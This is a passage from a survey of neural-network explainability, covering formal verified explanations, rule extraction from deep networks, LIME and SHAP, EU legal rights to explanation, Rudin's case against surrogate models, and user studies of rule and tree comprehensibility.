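The guarantee has become narrower as the networks have grown. These explanations fix some inputs and originally let the others take any value, but recent work usually lets the others change only slightly. For handwritten digits, Boumazouza and colleagues let each free pixel change by at most 0.05, where pixel values usually run from 0 to 1. If a network classifies an image as a 7, the explanation guarantees that it will still do so after changes that small, as long as the fixed pixels stay the same. The network might classify the image differently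 if the free pixels changed more, for example if the background were different.

### The size of network that proofs can reach

Verification is the slow part, and recent methods try to make each check faster or to need fewer of them. Bassan and colleagues merge neurons that behave alike and allow for the error this introduces, so any explanation they prove on the smaller network also holds for the original. But merging widens the ranges of possible scores, which can make a check inconclusive. In their example, which simplifies the merging, they fix only the third input. When they merge all three hidden neurons, the two scores range from 4 to 28 and from 17 to 59, which overlap, so the check is inconclusive. When they merge only two, the ranges are 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which don't overlap, so the check succeeds. On the image tasks, starting with a heavily merged network and splitting neurons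 only when necessary cut computing time by 36% to 56%.

Boumazouza and colleagues free many inputs at once. As in sensitivity analysis, testing inputs separately is not enough to show that this is safe. If fixing either of two inputs is enough to guarantee the answer, either can safely vary alone, but not both at once. Their program replaces the network with a linear bound on its output and calculates the most that each input could shift that bound toward a different answer. It can safely free a group of inputs if their combined effect is smaller than the margin by which the answer leads. This is the inequality MACIE used, applied to a bound on the network instead of to a single unit.

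The table shows some of the largest networks in the two papers. The weight counts are calculated from the layer sizes that Bassan and colleagues list.

| Work | Task | Network | Average time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bassan and colleagues, 2025 | Handwritten digits | 7 hidden layers of 200 units, about 400,000 weights | 2 minutes |
| Bassan and colleagues, 2025 | Small photographs | 2 convolutional and 3 fully connected layers, about 4.2 million weights | 20 minutes |
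| Bassan and colleagues, 2025 | Traffic signs | 2 convolutional and 2 fully connected layers, about 600,000 weights | 2 hours 51 minutes |
| Boumazouza and colleagues, 2026 | Small photographs | 5 convolutional and 2 fully connected layers, with shortcut links | 32 minutes for the main stage |

On the last network, exact methods ran out of time or memory. The method of Boumazouza and colleagues always finished, but it proves only that the fixed pixels are sufficient, not that all of them are necessary. Its main stage freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels. The paper reports a lower figure, 241, for the complete procedure, which is puzzling because the last stage should only free more pixels. By either figure, the explanation contains more than half of the pixels.

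On smaller networks, Boumazouza and colleagues compared their method with VERIX+, which they considered the best available. For a convolutional network that recognised traffic signs, their program took 7.4 seconds to find an explanation averaging 322 inputs, while VERIX+ took 185 seconds to find one averaging 338. On a fully connected network for traffic signs, their explanations were larger, averaging 333 inputs to VERIX+'s 313, although they write that theirs are consistently smaller.

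Larger images are another obstacle, because any pixel could be part of the explanation. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) tests how computing time grows when images of handwritten digits are enlarged from 28×28 pixels (784 in total) to 78×78 (6,084).

Another option is to choose a network that is easier to analyse. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) studies networks that compute a separate score from each input and add the scores up. The damage from freeing several inputs is then the sum of the damage each could do alone. If there are only two possible answers, a program can therefore find the smallest explanation, not just a minimal one, by freeing the least harmful inputs first and stopping when freeing the next could change the answer. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) studies additive networks that also have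 scores for combinations of inputs. In these networks, freeing two inputs together can do more damage than the sum of what each could do alone, so adding up the separate damages no longer works.

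## Extraction from deep networks and the legal demand for explanations since 2012

In 2012 a network with about 60 million weights won the best-known image recognition contest by a wide margin. Deep networks, which have multiple hidden layers, soon became the standard tool for images, speech and text. Extraction methods did not keep pace. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviewed 89 papers and found that most of the methods suited only networks with three hidden layers or fewer.

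### Links, pixels and unnamed units

Size was the most obvious obstacle. Subset search considers up to 2ⁿ sets of links for a unit with n links, which is 1,024 sets for 10 links and about a billion for 30. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so a hidden unit linked to every pixel has 2⁷⁸⁴ sets, a number with 237 digits. Limiting the search to sets of exactly four links would still leave 15.6 billion, and four pixels would rarely determine what such a unit does.

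Convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, connect each unit to only a small window of the previous layer. A unit with a 3 × 3 window on the image has nine links, which form only 512 possible sets. But a unit in the next layer may have a 3 × 3 window on the outputs of 16 filters, which gives it 144 links and about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets.

Even if the search had succeeded, the rules would have been hard to read. The promoter rules of the 1990s referred to nucleotides at known positions, which a biologist could interpret. A rule for recognizing digits would require pixel 300 to be dark and pixel 328 to be light, and it might fail if the digit were written slightly further left.

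The hidden units are no easier to interpret. Frosst and Hinton write in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017) that people can work out what activates a unit in the first hidden layer and what effect a unit in the last one has. A unit between them is hard to relate to either the inputs or the output, because its effect depends on all the other units in its layer.

### Rules for one layer at a time

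*Deep Logic Networks* (Tran and d'Avila Garcez, 2018) avoided the search altogether. Its method extracts rules from deep belief networks, an early kind of deep network trained one layer at a time, mostly without labels. It writes one rule for each hidden unit, with a confidence value, c. At first the rule includes every input, negated if its weight is negative, and c is the average absolute weight. The method then drops any input whose absolute weight is at most half of c, recalculates c, and repeats until nothing changes.

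For example, with weights of 6, 5, −4 and 1, c starts at 4, so the last input drops out. The remaining weights have an average size of 5, and each is larger than 2.5 in size. The result is "h if and only if x₁ and x₂ and not x₃", with confidence 5.

For a single layer, these rules lost almost no accuracy. A standard classifier recognised 98.55% of MNIST's test digits from the activity of 500 hidden units, and 98.53% from values calculated with the rules. The loss was much larger for complete networks with two hidden layers. Across 155 networks trained on MNIST, the rules' accuracy fell short of the networks' by 15.3% on average. The gap narrowed to 9.3% when Tran and d'Avila Garcez used the rules' errors to decide when to stop training, but stopping at a different point produces a different network.

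A person could not read the rules as reasons for the network's output, because a first-layer rule can list hundreds of pixels. For a network of this size, the method also produces a large number of rules: 1,500 about hidden units and another 10,000 that link the upper hidden units to the ten digits. Tran and d'Avila Garcez hoped the rules would pick out edges and shapes, but they left that analysis to future work. They did show that the rules save storage, since a condition takes one bit and a weight takes 64 bits.

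In *Neural-Symbolic Computing* (2019), d'Avila Garcez, Gori and colleagues acknowledged that methods that search through combinations, including d'Avila Garcez's own sound extraction, did not scale to the networks of the time. They wrote that knowledge extraction had therefore gradually received less attention, until researchers began to apply it to particular layers or modules.

In one such attempt, *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) returned to M-of-N rules. They ranked each unit's inputs by weight size and tested every rule of the form "M of the N heaviest inputs". A unit with 784 inputs has about 308,000 such rules, few enough for a computer to test them all. They scored each rule by its error plus a penalty for complexity, then varied the penalty to see how much accuracy simpler rules lost.

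One unit looked at a 5 × 5 patch in small pictures of clothing. Its most accurate rule required 5 of 13 pixel conditions and had an error of 2.5%. A moderate penalty produced a "3 of 4" rule with an error of 4.3%, and a heavy one produced a single condition with an error of 13%. (The paper prints these errors as 0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%, but its accuracy figures suggest that they are fractions.)

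For most hidden layers of the digit networks, Odense and d'Avila Garcez could not find rules that were both simple and accurate. They concluded that extraction may not work as a general way to explain a network's internal logic. But simple rules for the final layer, which turns hidden activity into an answer, were 98.7% accurate on digits, 98.8% on clothing and 99.9% on photographs of faces. These figures are less impressive than they look if each rule covers one possible answer, because a rule that never chose "seven" would be right for about 90% of digits. In one network, whose earlier layers had trained without labels, they found no accurate rules even for the final layer.

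Some of the final-layer rules used only three of 128 hidden units. A rule that short is easy to read, but its conditions refer to whether certain unnamed units are active. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suggested using a different method to show which parts of the image mattered to those units. They thought it impractical to write rules that run from pixels to answers.

### Rules for the whole network

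In *DeepRED* (2016), Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen extracted rules that predict a deep network's answers directly from its inputs. They knew of no earlier extraction algorithm tested on deep networks. Their program first learns a decision tree that predicts the answer from the last hidden layer, using tests such as "unit 2 is above 0.5". For each test, it learns a new tree that predicts the result from the layer below, and it repeats this down to the inputs. It then substitutes the lower rules into the upper ones until their conditions use only inputs.

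Substitution multiplies the number of rules. Suppose every rule has three conditions, and every condition requires two rules about the layer below. One rule about the top hidden layer becomes 2³ = 8 rules with nine conditions each. One layer further down, these become 8 × 2⁹ = 4,096 rules with 27 conditions each. DeepRED reduces this growth by deleting contradictory rules and redundant conditions, but the worst case is still exponential. The networks in its tests were small. The one for MNIST had 15 hidden units and only had to distinguish the digit 1 from the others.

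Zilke and colleagues built a network by hand to decide whether an odd number of its eight inputs were on. This is hard to learn from the network's answers alone, because knowing one input leaves the answer as uncertain as before. DeepRED extracted rules successfully by using the hidden layers, which divide the problem into easier steps. But substitution removes those steps from the final description. A complete set of ordinary rules for "odd" needs 128 rules with eight conditions each, although a person could state the principle in one sentence.

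In *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021) prevented the multiplication with a program called ECLAIRE, which learns separate rules from each hidden layer straight to the network's answer. For each rule, ECLAIRE takes the whole if-part and learns to predict from the inputs when it is true. The numbers of rules from different layers are therefore added together. All the rules that apply to a case vote on its classification.

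The table gives the average fidelity and number of rules for three methods: ECLAIRE; an improved version of DeepRED; and C5.0, a tree-learning program that received only the network's outputs.

| Task | ECLAIRE | DeepRED variant | C5.0 on the network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial task: do two of ten inputs differ? | 91.4%, 87 rules | 88.1%, 9,150 rules | 53.0%, 1 rule |
| Breast cancer, subtype by staining | 94.7%, 48 rules | 92.3%, 4,141 rules | 93.0%, 22 rules |
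| Breast cancer, subtype by tissue | 89.4%, 30 rules | 89.3%, 599 rules | 89.3%, 13 rules |
| Particle physics, MAGIC | 87.4%, 396 rules | 81.0%, 5,143 rules | 85.4%, 58 rules |
| Particle physics, MiniBooNE | 94.6%, 1,485 rules | 86.4%, 263 rules | 94.1%, 151 rules |
| Recognising 26 letters | 55.7%, 1,219 rules | 4.1%, 16,203 rules | 60.3%, 468 rules |

ECLAIRE was clearly better than DeepRED, but its advantage over C5.0 was less convincing. On the five non-artificial tasks, C5.0's fidelity was either higher than ECLAIRE's or within two percentage points of it, and C5.0 used fewer than half as many rules. Looking inside the network was essential only for the artificial task. On the letters task, where the network was right 95% of the time, none of the three methods described the network well.

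Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues consider the breast cancer rules easy to inspect because there are fewer than 50. A specialist could interpret the rules' conditions, which concern the activity of particular genes. But the voting makes the rules harder to use as reasons, because a doctor who finds one rule that fits a patient also has to find every other rule that fits and count the votes.

### A tree that replaces the network

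Frosst and Hinton thought it wise to give up explaining a network's decisions through its hidden units. Instead, they used the network to train a soft decision tree, which then did the classifying. Each internal node is a logistic unit that takes the pixels as input and outputs the probability of taking the right-hand branch. Each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the ten digits. The training targets combined the correct labels with the network's probabilities, a technique called distillation.

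On MNIST, a tree with eight levels of tests classified 94.45% of test digits correctly when it learned from the labels alone and 96.76% after distillation. The network scored 99.21%, so the distilled tree made about four times as many mistakes. Frosst and Hinton did not report fidelity, but these accuracies imply that the distilled tree and the network agreed on between 96.0% and 97.6% of digits.

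The explanation for an answer is the path to the most probable leaf. Each node's weights can be viewed as a picture. One node near the bottom separates 3 from 8 by checking the two places where extra strokes would close the loops of the 3. In a tree for the game Connect 4, the first node separates games with pieces at the edges from games with pieces in the centre. These examples are informative, but a full path on MNIST has eight pictures with 784 weights each. Every test is a weighted sum, the same kind of expression that earlier researchers had been trying to turn into rules.

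Such a tree is called a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the network, when it is used to explain the network rather than replace it. El Mekkaoui and colleagues judged closed-box surrogates the most suitable extraction methods for deep networks because they make no assumptions about the network's structure, but warned that these surrogates only approximate the network. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024), by contrast, presents an algorithm that uses the network's internal structure. It distils the network into a decision tree in polynomial time, faster than the best known methods for learning such trees from data or queries. The algorithm assumes that the network already represents the tree's paths internally, in a form that is easy to read off.

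### Scores for the inputs behind one answer

By the late 2010s, the usual explanation of a network's answer was a list of scores for its inputs. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, was one of two methods that became especially common. It makes many altered copies of a case, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of a photograph, and records the network's answer to each. It then fits a weighted sum to those answers, giving more importance to copies that resemble the original, and uses the sum's weights as the scores.

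Lundberg and Lee's SHAP, from 2017, uses a formula from game theory for dividing a reward among the members of a team. It can handle the case where sensitivity analysis failed in the early 1990s, a loan applicant whose high income and low expenses would each be enough for approval. SHAP starts from a baseline, here an applicant whom the network would refuse (output 0), and substitutes the real applicant's values in every possible order. If income comes first, it changes the output to 1 and expenses add nothing. If expenses come first, the reverse happens, so each fact scores 0.5 on average.

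An applicant cannot tell from these scores, as they could from a rule, whether losing one advantage would have led to a refusal. If the network required both a high income and low expenses, whichever fact came second would change the output from 0 to 1, so each would again score 0.5.

Computing exact SHAP scores can also require evaluating 2ⁿ combinations of n inputs, the same number that made subset search impossible. In practice, programs sample the combinations or use the structure of a particular kind of model.

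The basic idea was much older than either method, since Klimasauskas's sensitivity analysis dates from 1991. El Mekkaoui and colleagues point to another forerunner, a "causal index" from 1990 that multiplies the weights along each path from an input to an output and adds up the products. If an input reaches the output by two paths, one with weights 2 and 3 and the other with −1 and 4, its index is 6 − 4 = 2. LIME and SHAP improved on these methods mainly by changing several inputs together. They also let the user score patches of an image instead of single pixels, which partly solves the problem of meaningless conditions.

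LIME and SHAP suited deep networks because they can work from a network's outputs alone, and a user can shorten the result by showing only the highest scores. But they don't describe the whole network. Frosst and Hinton objected that LIME needs a new explanatory model for every region of interest. Some researchers combined the approaches by extracting rules for single cases. LORE, from 2018, fits a decision tree to altered copies of one case and produces a rule for the output and changes that would reverse it. Only three of the 81 extraction methods that El Mekkaoui and colleagues counted explained single outputs.

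### Explanation becomes a public demand

In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme on explainable AI, which ran from 2017 to 2021. Its goal was to produce models that people could understand and appropriately trust, without losing accuracy. Its plan listed three strategies: deep networks that learn explainable features, models that are interpretable from the start, and "model induction", which infers an approximate explainable model from any black-box model. Model induction was a new name for pedagogical extraction, although it also covered methods like LIME.

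A 1995 European directive entitled people to know the logic involved in automated decisions about them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are fully automated and have serious effects. Lawyers disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the system or reasons for the individual decision. Only the regulation's preamble, which is not binding, mentions an explanation of the decision reached.

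The EU Court of Justice ruled on the question on 27 February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the agency's automated assessment found her credit inadequate. The Court held that she could require the agency to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible.

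The Court held that giving a customer a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because she could not understand either. It suggested that the agency might tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests.

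Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of high-risk AI systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must give the person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's right, it also covers decisions in which a human official takes part. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

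Under the Act as adopted, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for systems in the listed areas. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules, but it covers only high-risk systems, so its practical effect before then would be uncertain if the rules were postponed.

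### Whether extracted rules would be enough

Credit assessment suits extraction because the inputs are named facts about a person, such as income and past payments, and are far fewer than the pixels in an image. A lender could also avoid the need for extraction by using a model simple enough to read, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends.

Where a lender does use a network, a surrogate tree may not meet the Court's requirement, because the tree's principles are not the ones "actually applied". If the tree agrees with the network on 95% of customers, the other 5% would receive reasons for a decision that the network did not make. Towell and Shavlik's results suggest that this 5% may include many of the customers whom the network had misjudged. The lender could check whether the tree agrees with the network about a particular customer, but the two may still reach the same answer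 for different reasons. A large set of exact rules would also fail the requirement, because it would not be concise.

Recent formal explanations fit the wording better because they are proved to hold for the network itself. Networks with a few dozen inputs are often small enough for a verifier to handle. But a customer might learn more from the Court's suggestion, and Klimasauskas's program could already have followed it without extracting any rules.

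Rules that describe the whole network would be more useful to an authority inspecting a lender's system than to a single customer. But an outside inspector may not have the customer records needed to build a good surrogate. Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*, show this problem with a network that predicts credit card defaults. They ran it on randomly generated customers and fitted a tree to its outputs. The tree predicted "no default" for anyone whose payment in the previous month exceeded 373,000, whatever their payment history. It agreed poorly with the network on real customers, but an inspector without their records could not have found this out.

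Marton and colleagues address this problem with a second neural network that takes the first one's weights as input and produces a decision tree. In the credit card example, this tree made more sensible distinctions and matched the original network much better on real customers. The inspector still could not measure the tree's fidelity on those customers, and would have to rely on a second unreadable network to explain the first.

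## Whether extracted rules explain the network: objections and tests with people

When a lender's network wrongly refuses a customer, extracted rules that also refuse her are more faithful to the network, while rules that approve her are more accurate. In *Rule Extraction*, Zhou (2004) argued that researchers had been pursuing both goals because the Brisbane survey had listed accuracy and fidelity together as measures of quality.

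### Copying mistakes or correcting them

Suppose a network sorts 100 cases into two classes and gets 10 wrong, and the extracted rules match it on the other 90. On each of the 10 mistakes, the rules can give either the network's answer, which raises their fidelity by one percentage point, or the right answer, which raises their accuracy by one percentage point.

| Mistakes the rules copy | Fidelity | Accuracy |
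|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 90% |
| 5 | 95% | 95% |
| 0 | 90% | 100% |

The two scores add up to 190 in every row, the highest total any set of rules can reach. If rules disagree with the network on a case it gets right, they lose a point on both scores.

Zhou called this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. In his own work, one setting of an algorithm had given high fidelity and moderate accuracy, and another had given the reverse. His solution was to make researchers state their purpose. Rule extraction "using" neural networks treats the network as a tool for finding accurate, readable rules, so fidelity does not matter. Rule extraction "for" neural networks aims to understand the network, so only fidelity matters. Rules that are more accurate than the network are then undesirable, because they can't show how it works. By these standards, Towell and Shavlik's promoter rules were good rules about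 DNA but explained the networks poorly, because they seldom reproduced the networks' errors.

Zhou is right that fidelity and accuracy can conflict, but the conflict often affects only a minority of cases. In Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease test, the networks misdiagnosed about 47 of 303 patients, and a TREPAN tree could not match both the network and the correct diagnosis for those patients. Where a tree disagreed with a network's correct diagnosis, fixing the disagreement would have raised both fidelity and accuracy.

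Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, extended the dilemma to programs that act repeatedly, such as one that drives a simulated car. In an experiment by Bewley and colleagues, the largest decision trees matched the original drivers' actions more than 99.9% of the time on new test data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as effective at avoiding crashes.

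Close copies can behave differently partly because small differences build up. A single different action can take the car to a position the original driver would never have reached, where the tree has had no examples to learn from. If one action in 1,000 differs at random, a drive of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of including at least one such action. Fidelity therefore depends on whether researchers measure it in the situations the original driver meets or in those the tree gets into. The original driver's situations are the natural choice for explaining the original, but the tree's matter more if the tree is going to drive.

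### Rudin's case for replacing the network

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued against using surrogates when a decision could seriously harm someone. A completely faithful surrogate would make the original model unnecessary, and any other surrogate gives some wrong explanations. A surrogate that agrees with a network 90% of the time misdescribes it the other 10%, and a user who cannot tell which explanations are wrong has no reason to trust any of them.

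Rudin's argument can be partly answered, because anyone who can run both models can discard the explanation whenever the two disagree. An explanation can also be incomplete without being wrong anywhere. The sound rules of Garcez and colleagues hold wherever they apply, but they cannot replace the network because they may leave some cases uncovered. Rudin's argument works best against surrogates that give an output for every case, such as TREPAN's trees.

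She also argued that the complicated model is often unnecessary. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again after release. It takes more than 130 factors into account. From data on one Florida county, a program called CORELS learned the following list:

1. If the person is aged 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
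2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

According to Rudin, this list and COMPAS make both kinds of error, false alarms and missed arrests, at similar rates. CORELS finds the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

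where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Older programs such as C4.5 choose conditions one at a time, and Rudin warns that they might use 200 conditions where five would be enough. CORELS rules out large groups of lists mathematically, so it can find the best one without trying them all.

A short list also gives staff fewer chances to make clerical errors. If they mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

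COMPAS is weak evidence about neural networks, though, because it is a black box due to secrecy rather than complexity. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin writes that people could probably interpret it if the company published it.

Her evidence from credit scoring is more relevant. A 2018 contest asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues instead won a prize with a readable model that added up separate scores. She reports no difference in performance between the readable models and the black boxes with explanations. In an earlier project on New York's power grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and the team gained more by reading the results and correcting the data.

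Rudin suggests that simple models often do well because many different models fit limited data about equally well, and a large enough set of such models will probably include a simple one. This conjecture is plausible, but it does not guarantee that a simple model will do well on any particular task.

She limits her claim about simple models mainly to data made up of meaningful facts, such as age or income. For images, she recommends networks with an extra layer that compares parts of a picture with typical parts of training pictures, such as a sparrow's throat. These networks were about as accurate as the networks they were built from. Their last step is readable, but the comparison still depends on the many ordinary layers before it.

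### When no simple model is as accurate

More recent comparisons only partly support Rudin. *Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?* (2024) tested five ways of producing readable rules on ten datasets. On average, a plain decision tree learned from the data classified cases more accurately than rules extracted from a neural network. But on many of the datasets, the best method extracted its rules from another kind of black box, a large collection of decision trees that predict jointly, so extraction was still useful for finding accurate rules. The experiment tuned each method to balance accuracy against the number of rules, so it does not show how accurate a simple model can be.

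Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, found a gap in test accuracy between networks and trees. They compared a network, a C4.5 tree learned from the data, and trees that TREPAN extracted from the network.

| Task | Network | C4.5 tree | TREPAN trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.65% | 81.97% | 86.02% |
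| Loan approval | 85.98% | 80.48% | 82.43% |

The extracted trees closed about a third of the gap between the C4.5 tree and the network on both tasks. However, C4.5 dates from the early 1990s, and a newer program such as CORELS might have found a better simple model. The heart-disease network's score may also be partly due to luck, since Craven and Shavlik's networks scored only 84.5% on data from the same source.

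The gap is harder to dispute for images, where even Frosst and Hinton's distilled tree made far more mistakes than their network. Nobody has a readable set of rules that could replace a current language model.

Rudin accepts that black boxes can help with discovery, for example by showing what accuracy a simple model should aim for. Extracted rules can contribute more directly if they suggest a relationship that scientists can check independently, as the promoter rules did.

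Extraction is also useful for audits, because an inspector often has to examine a system they cannot replace. Bewley describes a surrogate as a "scientific instrument" for revealing a model's flaws and biases. One of Rudin's own examples supports this use. A network that read chest X-rays had learned to rely on the word "portable", which appeared on some images and indicated the type of machine. Rudin writes that even a black box with an explanation would have exposed this problem.

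An inspector can use an imperfect surrogate to find a suspicious rule and then test whether the network follows it. Finding no suspicious rule is less informative, because the surrogate may have left out the input that matters.

Rudin proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. She also proposed a weaker rule requiring organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This rule would be useful even to people who disagree with her, because it would replace a general argument about accuracy with a measurement for each system.

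### The same answers for different reasons

Rudin's other objection is that a surrogate can give all the right answers but reach them from different facts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model that used race to COMPAS's scores, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replied that COMPAS may not use race at all. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that does not. She recommended calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

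A small example shows why the usual measures cannot detect this problem. Suppose a lender tests its network on 100 loan applicants. Thirty have missed a payment and also have a low income, and the network refuses them. The other 70 have done neither and the network approves them. Two sets of rules describe these results:

- **Set A:** refuse anyone who has missed a payment, and approve everyone else.
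- **Set B:** refuse anyone with a low income, and approve everyone else.

Both sets have 100% fidelity and the same accuracy and length. But a refused applicant given set A would conclude that she should have paid on time, while one given set B would conclude that she needed to earn more.

The lender can test the two sets by inventing an applicant who has missed a payment but has a high income. If the network refuses this applicant, set B is wrong, and if it approves the applicant, set A is wrong. TREPAN's invented cases would include such applicants, because these cases separate facts that always occur together in the data.

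Lehmann and colleagues' two logic programs matched a network on every possible input but explained one of its answers differently. Tests that compare only inputs and answers therefore cannot show which program better explains the network. A researcher would have to examine the network's internal calculations, which might resemble neither program.

How much this matters depends on why someone wants the explanation. If set A matched the network for every possible applicant, paying on time would change a refusal into an approval, whatever arithmetic the network used. That is enough for an applicant who wants to know what to change, but an engineer who wants to repair the network also needs to know how it calculates, because the repair has to alter that calculation.

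The trees that Confalonieri and colleagues extracted are a real example of explanations that give different reasons but have similar fidelity. Their program, Trepan Reloaded, modifies TREPAN with an ontology, a formal description of the concepts in a field and how they are related. It favors tests that use general concepts, on the theory that people understand these more easily. The program multiplies each test's information gain by a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for concepts with more subconcepts. In their loan example, "entity" has a multiplier of about 0.96 and "loan applicant" has one of 0.27. A feature missing from the ontology has a multiplier of 0, so the program never uses it.

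The loan ontology did not include credit history or education, so none of the trees built with it could use credit history, however much the network relied on it. One of these trees began with the applicant's gender. Yet the trees built with the ontology agreed with the network on 92.6% of cases on average, almost the same as the 92.7% for ordinary TREPAN trees. The fidelity scores alone would not show that applicants would get different reasons from the two kinds of tree.

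### Tests with readers

Researchers have seldom relied on readers to evaluate extracted rules, and El Mekkaoui and colleagues still define comprehensibility by the number and length of the rules. Confalonieri and colleagues point out that two methods related to theirs, Doctor XAI and ConceptTree, were introduced without direct tests of whether people understood the results.

In one of the main studies with readers, *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues gave people problems to solve with one of four formats. These were decision tables, which list combinations of conditions with their answers; decision trees; if-then rules; and oblique rules, whose conditions are weighted sums. People answered more accurately, quickly and confidently with tables, and most also preferred them.

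Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, note that the participants were inexperienced students. They answered more slowly, less accurately and less confidently when the models were larger, which gives some support to counting rules. They also found it considerably harder to answer logical questions about a model than to use it to classify a new case. The result for tables is awkward for extraction research, which had mostly produced rules and trees.

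How comprehensible people find an explanation also depends on more than its size. In an earlier study by Allahyari and Lavesson, people found trees more comprehensible than rules. Piltaver and colleagues suspect that participants rated some simple trees as hard to understand because the trees conflicted with what they already knew. If so, readers' ratings can favour the wrong explanation. When an X-ray network relies on the word "portable", for example, a doctor might find a faithful tree less comprehensible than a false one about lungs.

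The order of the rules matters too. *Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?* proposes counting the conditions behind each answer and averaging the counts over the cases. In an ordered list, each count includes the conditions of all the earlier rules. The last line of the CORELS list has no conditions of its own, but a reader reaches it only after checking the five conditions above it.

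This measure has not been tested on readers, but it is consistent with a user study that Confalonieri and colleagues describe. In that study, people with a background in programming and machine learning answered questions at least as accurately with trees as with ordered rule lists, even though the trees were much larger. They had some difficulty with the lists' conditional structure.

Confalonieri and colleagues tested their trees on 63 volunteers. Of these, 34 saw trees about loans and 29 saw trees about heart disease. Each volunteer worked with small, medium and large trees, built with and without the ontology. They used the trees to classify cases, to judge claims, such as that education could affect a woman's application, and to find a change that would reverse a decision.

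| Task | Correct with TREPAN | Correct with ontology | Average time with TREPAN | Average time with ontology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | 87% | 94% | 43 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Judge a statement | 78% | 90% | 28 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Find a change that reverses the decision | 49% | 67% | 117 seconds | 58 seconds |

The volunteers were also more confident with the ontology trees and rated them as easier to understand. On the first two tasks, the advantage remained after the researchers accounted for tree size. When volunteers compared trees side by side, they preferred the ontology trees at small and medium sizes, but at the large size the preference was clear only for loans.

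This is good evidence that the choice of features affects how easily people can read a tree. However, the volunteers were students, friends and acquaintances of the researchers, and 28 of the 63 had doctorates, so bank customers might find the trees harder. Even these volunteers got half the answers wrong when they used ordinary TREPAN trees to work out how to reverse a decision, the task closest to what a refused applicant needs.

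The study counted an answer as correct if it was right about the tree, so it did not measure whether anyone understood the network. For example, one statement was about education, which the loan ontology omitted. The correct answer for an ontology tree was therefore always that education had no effect, even if it affected the network's decisions. A volunteer could score full marks and still form a false belief about the network.

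Other studies compare rules or trees with different kinds of explanation. In *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022), participants found a decision tree more interpretable than a weighted sum as an explanation of an image network. *Evaluating XAI* compared rules with examples of past cases and came closer to testing what people had learned about the system. Rules seemed to help participants identify the factor that had decided a piece of advice, but neither rules nor examples enabled them to predict what the system would do next.

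## Language models: readable features, traced circuits and stated reasoning

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. When asked how it reached an answer, a current model can explain in ordinary sentences, which earlier networks could not do. But it produces the explanation by predicting tokens, just as it produced the answer, so the explanation may describe a calculation the network never made. Researchers have therefore kept looking inside the network for the reasons behind its answers.

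### Explanation among the aims of neurosymbolic AI

In 2020, extraction was still central to plans for combining networks with symbols. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020) argued that the next wave of AI would join deep learning to a layer of sound reasoning. They criticised deep networks for being brittle, for needing too much data and energy, and for lacking explanations, which they proposed to provide through extraction.

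D'Avila Garcez and Lamb accepted that a large set of rules may be no easier to understand than a large network. For a single case, though, they thought rules were certainly better, because a proof history shows why an outcome followed. MYCIN had the same advantage. But a proof built from extracted rules explains the network only if the rules match it. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb knew this, and complained that researchers had stopped measuring fidelity for many recent explanation methods, including LIME.

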